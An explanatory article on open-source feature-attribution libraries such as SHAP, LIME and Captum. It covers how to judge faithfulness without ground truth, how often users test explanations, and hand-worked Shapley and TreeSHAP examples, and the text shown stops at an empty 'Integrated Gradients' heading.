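# Open-source interpretability toolkits and how to judge their explanations without ground truth

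## What is a feature-importance explanation, and what would make one correct?

A feature-importance explanation gives each input of a machine-learning model a number that measures how much that input contributed to one particular output. Neural networks and other large models have too many parts for anyone to trace a prediction by hand, so researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) have written algorithms that compute these numbers, and free software libraries make the algorithms easy to use. Different algorithms often give different numbers for the same prediction, and there are usually no known correct values to check them against.

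Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) give a small medical example in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. A neural network predicts diabetes from the Pima Indians dataset, which holds measurements from 768 female patients: number of pregnancies, glucose, blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin, body mass index (BMI), age, and a "diabetes pedigree function" that reflects family history (*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, 2026). The network classifies one patient as diabetic. Rawal and colleagues ran four explanation methods on that output, and the table lists the features they single out from each result.

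| Method | Pushing towards "diabetic" | Pushing towards "not diabetic" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | Diabetes pedigree function | – |
| SHAP | Glucose | BMI |
| LIME | Glucose, BMI | Insulin |
| Integrated Gradients | Glucose, BMI | Blood pressure |

The patient, the network and the output are the same in every row. Three methods identify glucose as important, while the gradient method ranks family history highest. BMI counts towards the diagnosis under LIME and Integrated Gradients but against it under SHAP. A doctor who ran only one of the four methods would not know that the others gave different results.

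### The terms

A *model* is a function that takes inputs, called *features*, and returns an output. Features can be columns in a table, pixels or patches in an image, or words in a text. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use the example of a network for patients in critical care, whose features include age and pre-existing conditions. The *target*, which the network should predict, is an outcome such as death. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the known outcomes of past patients. For a new patient, the network then computes a *score*, such as a probability of 0.8, and the *prediction* is the class that corresponds to that score. Explanation methods mostly work on the score, because a small change in an input usually changes the score slightly but tends to leave a yes-or-no label the same.

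The technical name for this list of numbers is a *feature attribution*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as a vector φ(f, x), with one entry per feature, that distributes the credit or blame for the output f(x). Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a linear example that can be worked by hand. They take f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where every feature averages zero, and explain the input (1, 1, 1), which has an output of 6. Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average gives attributions of 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. The two common attribution methods that they compare both give this answer if the features are independent. If the features are correlated, the methods disagree even on this simple model, because one still gives 1, 2 and 3 while the other shifts credit between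 the correlated features.

These methods are *post hoc*, meaning they run after training and do not change the model. The alternative is to train a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Some post hoc methods fit a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and take the explanation from it. A *local* explanation covers one prediction, while a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its data. In the critical-care example, a global method gives age a single importance score, and a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

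Christoph Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes modelling as a series of layers. People record data about the world, an algorithm learns a model from the data, and an explanation method adds a layer for people to read. One can therefore judge an explanation against the model, the world, or the person who reads it, and "correct" means something different in each case.

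### Faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it is true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, but they admit that nobody has settled what a "reasoning process" is or how to compare two of them. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) ask that an explanation accurately represent the model's behaviour for a particular input, which is easier to observe than its reasoning process.

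Medical knowledge cannot settle whether an explanation in the diabetes case is faithful, because faithfulness concerns how one particular network reached its prediction for one particular patient. Glucose is related to diabetes, and in *A Causal Argumentation Method* a pruned decision tree trained on the same dataset splits on glucose first and on age and BMI afterwards. This makes the gradient method's answer look odd, but it is evidence about diabetes and the data, not about the network. Rawal and colleagues stress that several models, called a "Rashomon set", can make nearly the same predictions by different internal routes. If two networks both output "diabetic" for this patient, one because of her glucose and the other because of her family history, faithful explanations of them have to differ, and medical knowledge cannot show which of the two networks one has.

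The numbers also need a defined meaning before anyone can judge their accuracy. If glucose gets 0.4, that could be a prediction of how far the score would fall if glucose were average. It could also be meant only to rank glucose above insulin, or to shortlist it as a feature that matters. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the same attribution supports all of these readings, and a list that ranks the features correctly may still predict changes in the score badly. Sarpong and Commey go further and call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed", because each method makes its own assumptions about what importance is.

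Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. An explanation approximates a complicated function and loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find inputs on which it is wrong. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

### True of the model, false of the world

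An attribution can describe a model accurately and still mislead about the world. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a very small example. The model receives a quantity of interest s only in a mixture with a disturbance d, as the feature x₁ = s + d. A second feature is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so anyone who judges importance by the size of the weights will conclude that the two features matter equally, although x₂ on its own carries no information about s.

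Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct the blood-pressure reading. A large importance score for age is therefore a good reason for a programmer to keep the age column, but it would mislead a researcher who took it as a sign that age is linked to the disease.

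The disturbance cancels in x₁ − x₂, which complicates faithfulness too. If someone edits x₂ alone in the spreadsheet, the output changes, but if the disturbance itself changes in the world, both features change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues take such cases as a reason to doubt that "the model uses this feature" has a clear meaning without knowledge of how the data arose. This seems a fair objection to anyone who draws conclusions about the world from an attribution. It has less force against the programmer, whose question about the column has a plain answer.

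Chen and colleagues show with real data that explaining a model and explaining the data can give different results. They trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference but deliberately leaving out BMI. They then computed Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP, in two ways. The first gave BMI no importance because the model doesn't use it. The second gave BMI some of the credit because it correlates with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues call the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and argue that the choice between them should depend on the application.

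Chen and colleagues tested this on loans and on genes. For the loans, they reset hypothetical applicants' most important features to the average, one at a time, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further when they chose the features using the attributions that were true to the model. This result is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, because those attributions rank features by exactly the change that resetting them produces. The gene experiment is more informative. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and checked which ranking found more of the 40. The attributions that were true to the data did better, because they spread credit over groups of correlated genes of which the model used only a few.

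Even an attribution that respects the correlations in the data does not show what would happen if someone intervened in the world. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data came about. They add that authors rarely state these assumptions, and that the assumptions hold even less often.

### Plausibility

An explanation's *plausibility* is how convincing it is to people, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating this from faithfulness. They describe a system in which a second program, trained on justifications written by people, writes a justification for each prediction. These justifications may well sound sensible, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. A judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg write that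 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all here. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was right.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. A user who trusts the model when the highlights look sensible and doubts it when they fall on punctuation will make better decisions than a user without them, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, since anyone who understood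 the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

A well-known experiment with photographs shows that an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. An explanation that highlights the snow is therefore faithful to the classifier, but it doesn't identify what distinguishes a wolf from a husky. Highlighting the muzzle and ears would seem right to a zoologist but would misrepresent how this classifier works.

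Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After the students had seen LIME's explanations of the same photographs, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. An explanation that faithfully exposed the model's flaw was therefore useful. However, the group was small and answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the photographs a second time. Nearly half had also guessed the snow without help, which would be harder with a subtler flaw.

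According to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), even much newer image encoders in wide use, such as CLIP and SigLIP 2, are still sensitive to backgrounds, and a medical imaging model may link a disease to a particular type of scanner. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) mentions pneumonia detectors that might rely on metal tokens in the image instead of signs of the disease.

### What people need the numbers for

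In *Goals of Interpretability*, another chapter of his textbook, Molnar gives three reasons for wanting an explanation: to improve a model, to justify it and its predictions, and to discover something about the world. A scientist looking for disease genes has the third goal and may not care about the model at all. But an unfaithful explanation directly harms most other users. If a classifier relies on snow but the explanation points to the muzzle, the developer will try to fix the wrong thing. A clinician may accept a diagnosis believing that it is based on medical evidence when it is actually based on which scanner was used.

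An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model discriminates needs more than a faithful explanation. Haufe and colleagues observe that a non-zero weight on sex or race can mean either that the model exploits the attribute or that it subtracts the attribute's influence from other features, and you can't tell which from the weight alone. Someone refused credit also has a legal interest in a faithful explanation. Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation of the United States credit rules requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered". An applicant given an unfaithful list of reasons might spend a year paying down a debt that never counted against them.

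## Which open-source libraries are used, and how often is their output tested?

Free libraries implement all four methods that disagreed about the diabetic patient. SHAP and LIME each have a Python library named after them, and Captum, a library for neural networks built with PyTorch, includes both gradients and Integrated Gradients. Anyone with a trained model can use these libraries to get an attribution in a few lines of code. Testing the attribution takes extra work, and evidence from downloads and published papers suggests that most users skip it.

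### What goes in and what comes out

SHAP's introduction, reproduced on pypilb.vercel.app's *shap* page, starts with a model that estimates house prices in California. The user gives the library the trained model and the data on the houses, and gets back one number per feature for each house. Each number shows how far that feature pushes the estimate up or down from a base value, which is the model's average output over the training data. The numbers for a house add up to the difference between its estimate and the base value. Averaging their sizes over all the houses turns these local explanations into a global ranking of the features. For a neural network that classifies images, the user also supplies *background data*, a set of inputs that stand in for a feature being absent. The introduction uses 100 random training images for this, and SHAP returns a score for every pixel.

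LIME explains single predictions of classifiers for text, tables and images, according to Anaconda's *lime* page. The user supplies one input and a function that returns the model's class probabilities. LIME then fits a small linear surrogate model around that input and returns the surrogate's weights. It doesn't use the model's internals, so it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

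Captum needs a PyTorch model, an input, the output to explain and, for many of its methods, a *baseline*, a single reference input that serves the same purpose as background data. The example on its page on PyPI, the Python package index, uses a toy network with three inputs. The output is 1 for the baseline, where all three inputs are zero, and about −2.15 for the example input. Integrated Gradients gives the three features −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01, which add up to −3.15, the change in the output. Captum also returns a "convergence delta", the difference between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in the output, which is less than a millionth in this example.

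A small delta means that the total is right, but the method may still have divided it incorrectly among the features. GradientShap, another method in Captum, scores the same input's features −0.15, −1.62 and −1.58, which gives the first feature about a quarter of its earlier score. Some of that difference is noise, because GradientShap samples randomly and the example draws only four samples.

The table compares these three libraries with six others that programmers often consider alongside them.

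| Library | What the user supplies | What comes back for one prediction | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | A model and often background data; tables, text or images | Scores that add up to the output's distance from a base value | MIT |
| LIME | One input and a function that returns class probabilities; tables, text or images | Weights of a linear surrogate model | BSD |
| Captum | A PyTorch model, an input and often a baseline | A score for each element of the input | BSD |
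| InterpretML | A table on which to train a readable model, or an existing model | Scores per feature | MIT |
| DALEX | A model in R or Python, with its data table | A feature-by-feature breakdown, or curves that show the output as one feature varies | GPL |
| ELI5 | Mostly scikit-learn and tree models | Each feature's weight or contribution; for text, highlighted words | MIT |
| AI Explainability 360 | A dataset or a model, depending on the method | Scores, rules or comparable cases | Apache 2.0 |
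| Alibi Explain | A model or prediction function; tables, text or images | Scores, rules, or altered inputs that would change the prediction | Business Source License since 2024 |
| OmniXAI | A model and its data; tables, images, text or time series | Scores or altered inputs, from a choice of methods | BSD |

The nine libraries overlap in the algorithms they include. InterpretML (from Microsoft), AI Explainability 360 (from IBM), Alibi Explain (from Seldon) and OmniXAI (from Salesforce) all include SHAP's algorithm, and most of them include LIME's too. If two of these libraries return the same SHAP scores for a patient, the agreement isn't independent evidence that the scores are right, because both ran the same algorithm. InterpretML also includes the "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up one learned curve per feature, plus a few curves for pairs of features. Its explanations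 can come straight from the model instead of a post hoc method.

An *evaluation library* scores explanations instead of producing them. The best known is Quantus, which evaluates explanations of neural networks. It takes a model, some inputs with their labels, and the attributions, and returns a score for each input on whichever of its more than 30 metrics the user picks. OpenXAI, which works on tabular data, also supplies datasets and trained models so that people who develop different methods can compare results on the same material. BEExAI automates such a comparison for tabular data by training the models, running several attribution methods and listing their scores side by side. Xplique, written for TensorFlow, and xai_evals, for tabular data and images, can produce attributions as well as score them.

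None of the five contains the right attribution for the diabetic patient. They compute substitutes for it, such as how far the output falls after someone blanks the highest-ranked features, or how much the attribution changes after a small change to the input. The explanation libraries also include a few such scores. Captum has two, called infidelity and sensitivity, and AI Explainability 360 has two of its own.

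### Upkeep and licences

SHAP is under active development. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.52.0 to 28 May 2026, after releases in October and November 2025 and March 2026, and DepScope's *shap* page still listed it as the newest version in July. Version 0.52.0 included work from more than 25 first-time contributors. In March 2024, however, the project used its release notes to appeal for more maintainers. Frequent releases can also cause problems for users. The March 2024 version changed the results for models with several outputs from a list to an array, which can break existing programs.

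PyPI now has version 0.9.0 of Captum, which reached Anaconda, a separate package index, around mid-April 2026. Many descriptions of the library cover only versions up to 0.8.0, which DepScope's *captum* page dates to 27 March 2025. Captum's developers have retired Captum Insights, a companion tool that displayed attributions in a browser.

LIME's last Python release, 0.2.0.1, came out on 26 June 2020, according to the release history on piwheels' *lime* page. The method hasn't changed since, so the old code still computes what it always did. But Python and the numerical libraries LIME depends on have changed, and anyone who installs the standard package gets none of the fixes programmers may have made since the release. Quantus was last updated on 21 July 2025, with version 0.6.0.

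Alibi Explain is no longer open source in the usual sense. Seldon (2024) announced on 22 January that all future releases would move from the Apache 2.0 licence to the Business Source License, which it calls "source available". The code stays public and is free to use for development and testing, but production use requires a paid commercial licence. Seldon's stated reasons included reducing "the threat of others benefitting from our efforts". The change applies only to new versions, so a bank that wants to use Alibi to explain live credit decisions can either pay or stay on an older version without later fixes.

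### Who uses them

Programmers' public requests for help leave a record of which tools they use. *Exploring the black box* (Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) studied questions about explainable AI from three Stack Exchange forums: Stack Overflow, Data Science and Artificial Intelligence. The researchers first searched GitHub and narrowed 7,840 repositories down to the 35 most popular tools. They then used the forums' topic tags to find 999 relevant questions posted up to 2023. A topic-modelling program sorted these into ten topics, and two of the researchers read a sample of 278 to divide the topics further.

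About three-quarters of the questions were tagged with a particular tool, and SHAP accounted for 67.2% of those. LIME had 14.8%, Yellowbrick 9.8%, ELI5 3.8%, DALEX 2.7% and AIF360 1.7%. Yellowbrick mainly draws diagnostic charts and AIF360 measures fairness, so SHAP's share among the libraries that explain predictions is about 76%. The count omits Captum and InterpretML because they had no tags of their own on the forums. Each has thousands of stars on GitHub, and InterpretML has more than twice as many as ELI5. SHAP's 67.2% therefore covers only questions about six tools and probably overstates its share of all use.

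Most of the trouble was practical. Troubleshooting made up 38% of the sample, followed by the interpretation of features at 20% and charts at 14%. One of the two largest sub-topics was how to style a plot, for instance how to make SHAP's colours visible on a dark background. The most common troubles differed from tool to tool:

- For SHAP, 26% of questions concerned errors, 19% charts, and 17% how the library calculates its values or what they mean.
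- For LIME, 47% were about getting the library to work with a particular model or kind of data. One user asked why LIME displayed different probabilities from the classifier it was explaining.
- For ELI5, 61% were about errors.
- For DALEX, 55% were about fitting the library to a model.

The figures for the smaller tools are based on very few cases. DALEX accounts for only 2.7% of the questions, or about 20. It looks by far the hardest tool to get help with, since 80% of its questions had no accepted answer and the median wait for one was 221 hours, but that median is based on about four answers. SHAP's figures are based on about 500 questions, 70% of which also had no accepted answer.

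Some users had noticed that explanations can conflict. One asked why the built-in importance scores in XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, ranked a variable differently than SHAP did. But none of the 40 sub-topics that Sayyadnejad and colleagues identified is about checking whether an explanation is right. Forum questions are a poor guide to how often people test explanations, though, because someone who does so successfully has no reason to post.

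Download counts cover the libraries that are missing from the forums. In late April 2026, DepScope listed 3,339,497 weekly downloads for SHAP and 110,140 for LIME. In May, it listed 112,705 for LIME and 108,350 for Captum. SHAP's downloads are growing quickly. ClickHouse listed 7.5 million a month in spring 2025, and pypilb.vercel.app listed 12,311,483 over 30 days in May 2026.

Download counts don't show how many people use a library, though. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap* page warns that its counts may include automated builds and mirrors. A company's servers may reinstall SHAP every time they rebuild and test the company's software after a change, and a mirror copies whole packages so that others can download them from a nearer server. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how to count only downloads made with pip, the standard installer. This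 excludes many mirrors but not automated builds, which also use pip.

Installing other packages can also install SHAP. An older count on code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* page lists 298 packages that depend on it, and somebody who installs one of them may never ask for an explanation. SHAP in turn lists LIME as an optional dependency. The counts support a rough ranking, with SHAP far ahead and LIME and Captum about level, but they don't show how many people read an attribution or whether anyone acted on it.

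### How often people test the output

Quantus had 1,385 downloads over 30 days in November 2026. SHAP's download count for May was almost 9,000 times as large, a gap too big for seasonal variation to explain.

Dependencies and automated builds could account for part of the gap in downloads, but LIME and Captum, which are less widely embedded in other software, each had more than 300 times as many downloads as Quantus. GitHub stars depend much less on automated traffic, and in Sayyadnejad and colleagues' list SHAP had 19,819 stars and Quantus 394, a ratio of about 50 to 1. Quantus was also the only dedicated evaluation library among their 35 tools. Its download count also includes automated traffic. Over the latest quarter, only 59% of its downloads were of the current version, and several versions from years ago had between 60 and 100 each. Few people would choose to install those, so mirrors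 seem a likelier cause.

Researchers can test an explanation without Quantus, by using the scores in Captum or writing a short script that blanks a feature and measures the change in the output. Published papers are better evidence of how often explanations are tested, because researchers normally report the tests they ran.

In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) reviewed papers that apply AI to a practical problem and describe the result as explainable. They searched Scopus for papers from 2016 to 2022 that referred to SHAP or LIME, kept the open-access ones, and had 187 left after reading the full texts. In 152 of these (81%), they found no evaluation of the explanation method.

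| What the paper used | Evaluated | Not evaluated | Share not evaluated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 10 | 92 | 90% |
| LIME | 3 | 14 | 82% |
| Several methods together | 6 | 13 | 68% |
| A new explanation method | 16 | 33 | 67% |
| All papers | 35 | 152 | 81% |

Their standard was lenient, since any qualitative or quantitative experiment on the quality of the attributions counted as a test, even a case study. The six papers that used several methods counted because they compared the results. Such a comparison can reveal a disagreement like the one over the diabetic patient's BMI, but it can't show which method is right. A stricter standard would have put the share of untested explanations above 81%. The sample also leaves out papers behind paywalls, and a single author did the full-text reading, so nobody measured how often a second reader would have disagreed.

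Mainali and Weber argue that an attribution method that did well on one model can't be relied on to do well on the next, because the performance of these methods varies substantially and what counts as a good explanation depends on the user and the task. If they are right, the 92 papers that used SHAP and tested nothing can't be defended on the grounds that the method is well known. A hospital doesn't prove that a standard statistical test works before running it, but such a test comes with stated conditions under which its answer is valid. SHAP's scores always add up to the right total, but this is true of misleading attributions as well as helpful ones.

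The people who invent explanation methods test them more often. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a method. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation, and most methods explained single predictions. One in three papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable and that the authors may have picked for that reason. One in five included a user study.

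As the husky classifier showed, an explanation can look right without being faithful, or the reverse, so an example that looks reasonable is weak evidence of faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues therefore list "correctness" and "coherence", their names for faithfulness and plausibility, as two of twelve properties that researchers should assess separately. The other ten include an explanation's size and whether similar inputs get similar explanations, so a paper that went beyond anecdotes may still not have tested faithfulness.

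By these counts, about two-thirds of the conference papers tested their new method in some way, compared with one-third of the new methods in Mainali and Weber's sample, even though Mainali and Weber counted case studies as tests. This is most likely because reviewers at a leading machine-learning conference expect experiments on whatever a paper proposes. In an applied paper, the new result is usually the prediction model, and the explanation is an addition that reviewers may not examine.

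Both reviews cover a period when evaluation libraries were new or did not yet exist, and testing habits may have improved since. However, *Unifying VXAI* (2026), a more recent systematic review, found that the field still lacks standard protocols and a consensus on metrics. A team that installs Quantus today therefore has to decide which of its 30 or more metrics to trust.

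## How do the libraries compute importance?

Anyone who wants to test an attribution first has to know what the algorithm measures. Most attribution algorithms change some of the inputs and record how the output moves. They differ in which inputs they change together, what values they put in, and how they combine the results. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how much depends on these choices:

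f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 0.1 + 0.5·x₁·x₂ + 0.3·x₃

Each feature is either 0 or 1. Imagine that the score is a patient's risk of a complication, that x₁ and x₂ stand for two drugs that are harmful only in combination, and that x₃ stands for smoking. The eight possible patients have these scores:

| Drugs taken | Non-smoker | Smoker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| First only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
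| Both | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The patient whose score we want to explain takes both drugs and smokes, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the score is 0.9. The baseline is a non-smoker who takes neither drug, (0, 0, 0), with a score of 0.1. An attribution has to account for the difference of 0.8. Smoking always adds 0.3. The other 0.5 appears only when the patient takes both drugs, and the methods credit it differently.

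### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest method, *occlusion*, resets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the score falls. Resetting either drug alone lowers the patient's score from 0.9 to 0.4, and resetting smoking lowers it to 0.6. The attribution is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), which ranks smoking last. For images, the usual version slides a grey patch across the picture and records the fall in score at each position.

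Each of these numbers is correct as the change in the model's output if only that feature changed. But they add up to 1.3, more than the 0.8 to be explained, because occlusion counts the interaction between the drugs twice. Occlusion can also miss an effect. If either drug alone were enough to cause the harm, removing one would change nothing, and both would score zero.

A *gradient* is the slope of the score as one feature changes very slightly. For the first drug the slope is 0.5·x₂, for the second it is 0.5·x₁, and for smoking it is 0.3. At (1, 1, 1) this again gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Captum computes a neural network's gradient in a single backward pass, so this method needs less computation than most. It also needs no baseline. However, it measures only the slope at the input itself. If a network already gives its answer a probability near 1, the score may be nearly flat there, so even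 the feature that produced that probability can have a gradient close to zero. Gradients also depend on units, so recording age in decades instead of years makes its gradient ten times as large.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a model, the method starts from the baseline and switches the features to the patient's values one at a time, in a random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in the score when it is switched, and its *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders.

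Three features can be ordered in six ways. The first drug gets the full 0.5 in the three orders where it comes after the second drug and 0 in the other three, so it averages 0.25. The second drug also averages 0.25, and smoking gets 0.3 in every order. The result is (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), which ranks smoking first.

The general formula groups the orders by the set S of features that come before feature i:

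φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

Here d is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the patient's values. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the features in S come first. For the first drug, the two sets that contain the second drug have weights of 1/6 and 1/3, and 0.5 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 0.25.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that among methods that express the score as a sum of feature effects, only this formula has three properties. The attributions add up to the difference in score ("local accuracy"). A feature missing from the input gets zero ("missingness"). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall ("consistency"). The proof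 takes v as given, so it doesn't determine what should replace an absent feature.

Splitting the 0.5 equally is also a convention, though many people find it natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 online workers a small tree in which fever and cough together raised a disease risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. An equal division was the most common answer, and a minority gave more to one symptom or the other. This is evidence of plausibility, since the workers were judging what seemed fair to them.

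### What the baseline decides

Suppose the comparison patient already takes the second drug, so the baseline is (0, 1, 0). Her score is still 0.1. The patient whose score we are explaining now differs from her only in the first drug and smoking, and adding the first drug always raises the score by 0.5. The Shapley values become (0.5, 0, 0.3). The second drug gets 0 because both patients take it.

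| Baseline | Its score | First drug | Second drug | Smoking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average over all eight patients | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.15 |

All four rows are correct Shapley values for the same patient and model. Sarpong and Commey conclude from a similar product of two features that each attribution is valid for its own baseline, because each is based on a different comparison. You can't identify the right baseline from the total either, since the first two rows both add up to 0.8.

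The last row uses background data, as SHAP usually does, instead of a single baseline. The algorithm fills in an absent feature from each background patient and averages the scores. Smoking now ranks last. Half of the background patients smoke, which halves smoking's contribution, but only a quarter take both drugs, so the drugs' contributions shrink less.

An all-zero baseline can be unrealistic for real data. In the diabetes dataset, it would describe a woman with a blood pressure of zero, unless someone had first rescaled the columns so that zero meant the average. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems, and a single reference value or a summary of the data for larger ones.

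### KernelSHAP

Computing Shapley values exactly requires scoring every subset of the features. There are eight subsets in the worked model, 256 for the eight columns of the diabetes data, and over a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP, SHAP's method for any kind of model, estimates the values with a regression, so a sample of the subsets can be enough.

It switches random subsets of features to their background values and runs the model on each result. It then fits a surrogate model of the form φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d·z_d, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i kept the patient's value and 0 if it didn't. A subset that keeps k of the d features gets the weight

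(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. For three features the weight is 1/3 for each of the six subsets that keep one or two features. It is infinite for the empty subset and the full one, which forces the surrogate to pass exactly through 0.1 and 0.9. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients of the best fit over all subsets are the Shapley values. In the worked model the best fit is 0.1 + 0.25z₁ + 0.25z₂ + 0.3z₃.

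This surrogate gets four of the eight patients exactly right and overstates the risk of each patient who takes only one drug by 0.25. A reader who used the attribution to predict the effect of the patient stopping one drug would expect the risk to fall by 0.25, but it would fall by 0.5. No linear formula can reproduce the interaction, so any linear fit must be wrong for at least one patient.

By default, the SHAP library evaluates 2,048 subsets of features, plus two more subsets for each feature. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, it also keeps only ten features unless the user changes the setting. For a model with 30 features, the default therefore gives at least 20 of them a score of zero, even if the model uses them. Lundberg and Lee's proof covers a regression without this selection step.

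### TreeSHAP in its two versions

Lundberg, Erion and Lee found a much faster exact method for ensembles of decision trees, which are common models for tabular data. Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, passes down each tree once and tracks the share of all possible feature subsets that would reach each leaf. It keeps subsets of different sizes apart because the Shapley formula weights them differently. The running time grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every added feature. On a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, an explanation took 0.08 seconds.

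TreeSHAP has two versions, which treat absent features differently. The *interventional* version fills them in from background data, as KernelSHAP does. The *path-dependent* version needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way.

The two versions can disagree when features are correlated. Suppose the training data has 200 patients, of whom 90 take both drugs, 90 take neither, and ten take each drug alone. Half of each group smokes. One tree in the model checks for the first drug and then the second, and adds 0.5 if the patient takes both. Another tree handles smoking. The attributions for the patient who takes both drugs and smokes are:

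| Version | First drug | Second drug | Smoking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional, all 200 patients as background | 0.1375 | 0.1375 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent | 0.2375 | 0.0375 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree checks the second drug first | 0.0375 | 0.2375 | 0.15 |

The path-dependent version favours whichever drug the tree checks first. If only the first drug is known, the algorithm reaches the split on the second drug among patients who take the first, 90% of whom take both. If only the second drug is known, the algorithm sends half the weight each way at the split on the first drug, because the counts there cover all 200 patients.

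Reversing the order of the splits changes no patient's score, so the two trees compute the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes a property called *implementation invariance*, which says that an attribution should depend only on the function a model computes, not on how the model was built. The paper lists SHAP among the methods that have this property. SHAP does have it when the background data is fixed, but the example shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP does not.

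Users may not realise which version they are running. According to the SHAP documentation, the default since version 0.47 is "auto", which uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent one otherwise, so leaving out this optional argument changes the definition of importance. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows for the interventional version, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

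The choice of units also affects the attributions. For a classifier built with XGBoost, the default attributions add up to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), not the probability p. If the score in the worked example is a probability and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), the Shapley values in log-odds are about 1.30 for each of the two drugs and 1.79 for smoking. Each drug then gets 73% as much credit as smoking, compared with 83% when the units are probabilities.

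Lundberg and colleagues also define *interaction values*, which avoid some of the ambiguity by reporting pairs of features separately. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), each drug gets 0 for its own effect and 0.25 as its half of the pair's 0.5. This shows that the drugs matter only together, which is not clear from (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). However, interaction values need a table with one entry for every pair of features, and computing them multiplies the running time by the number of features.

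### Integrated Gradients

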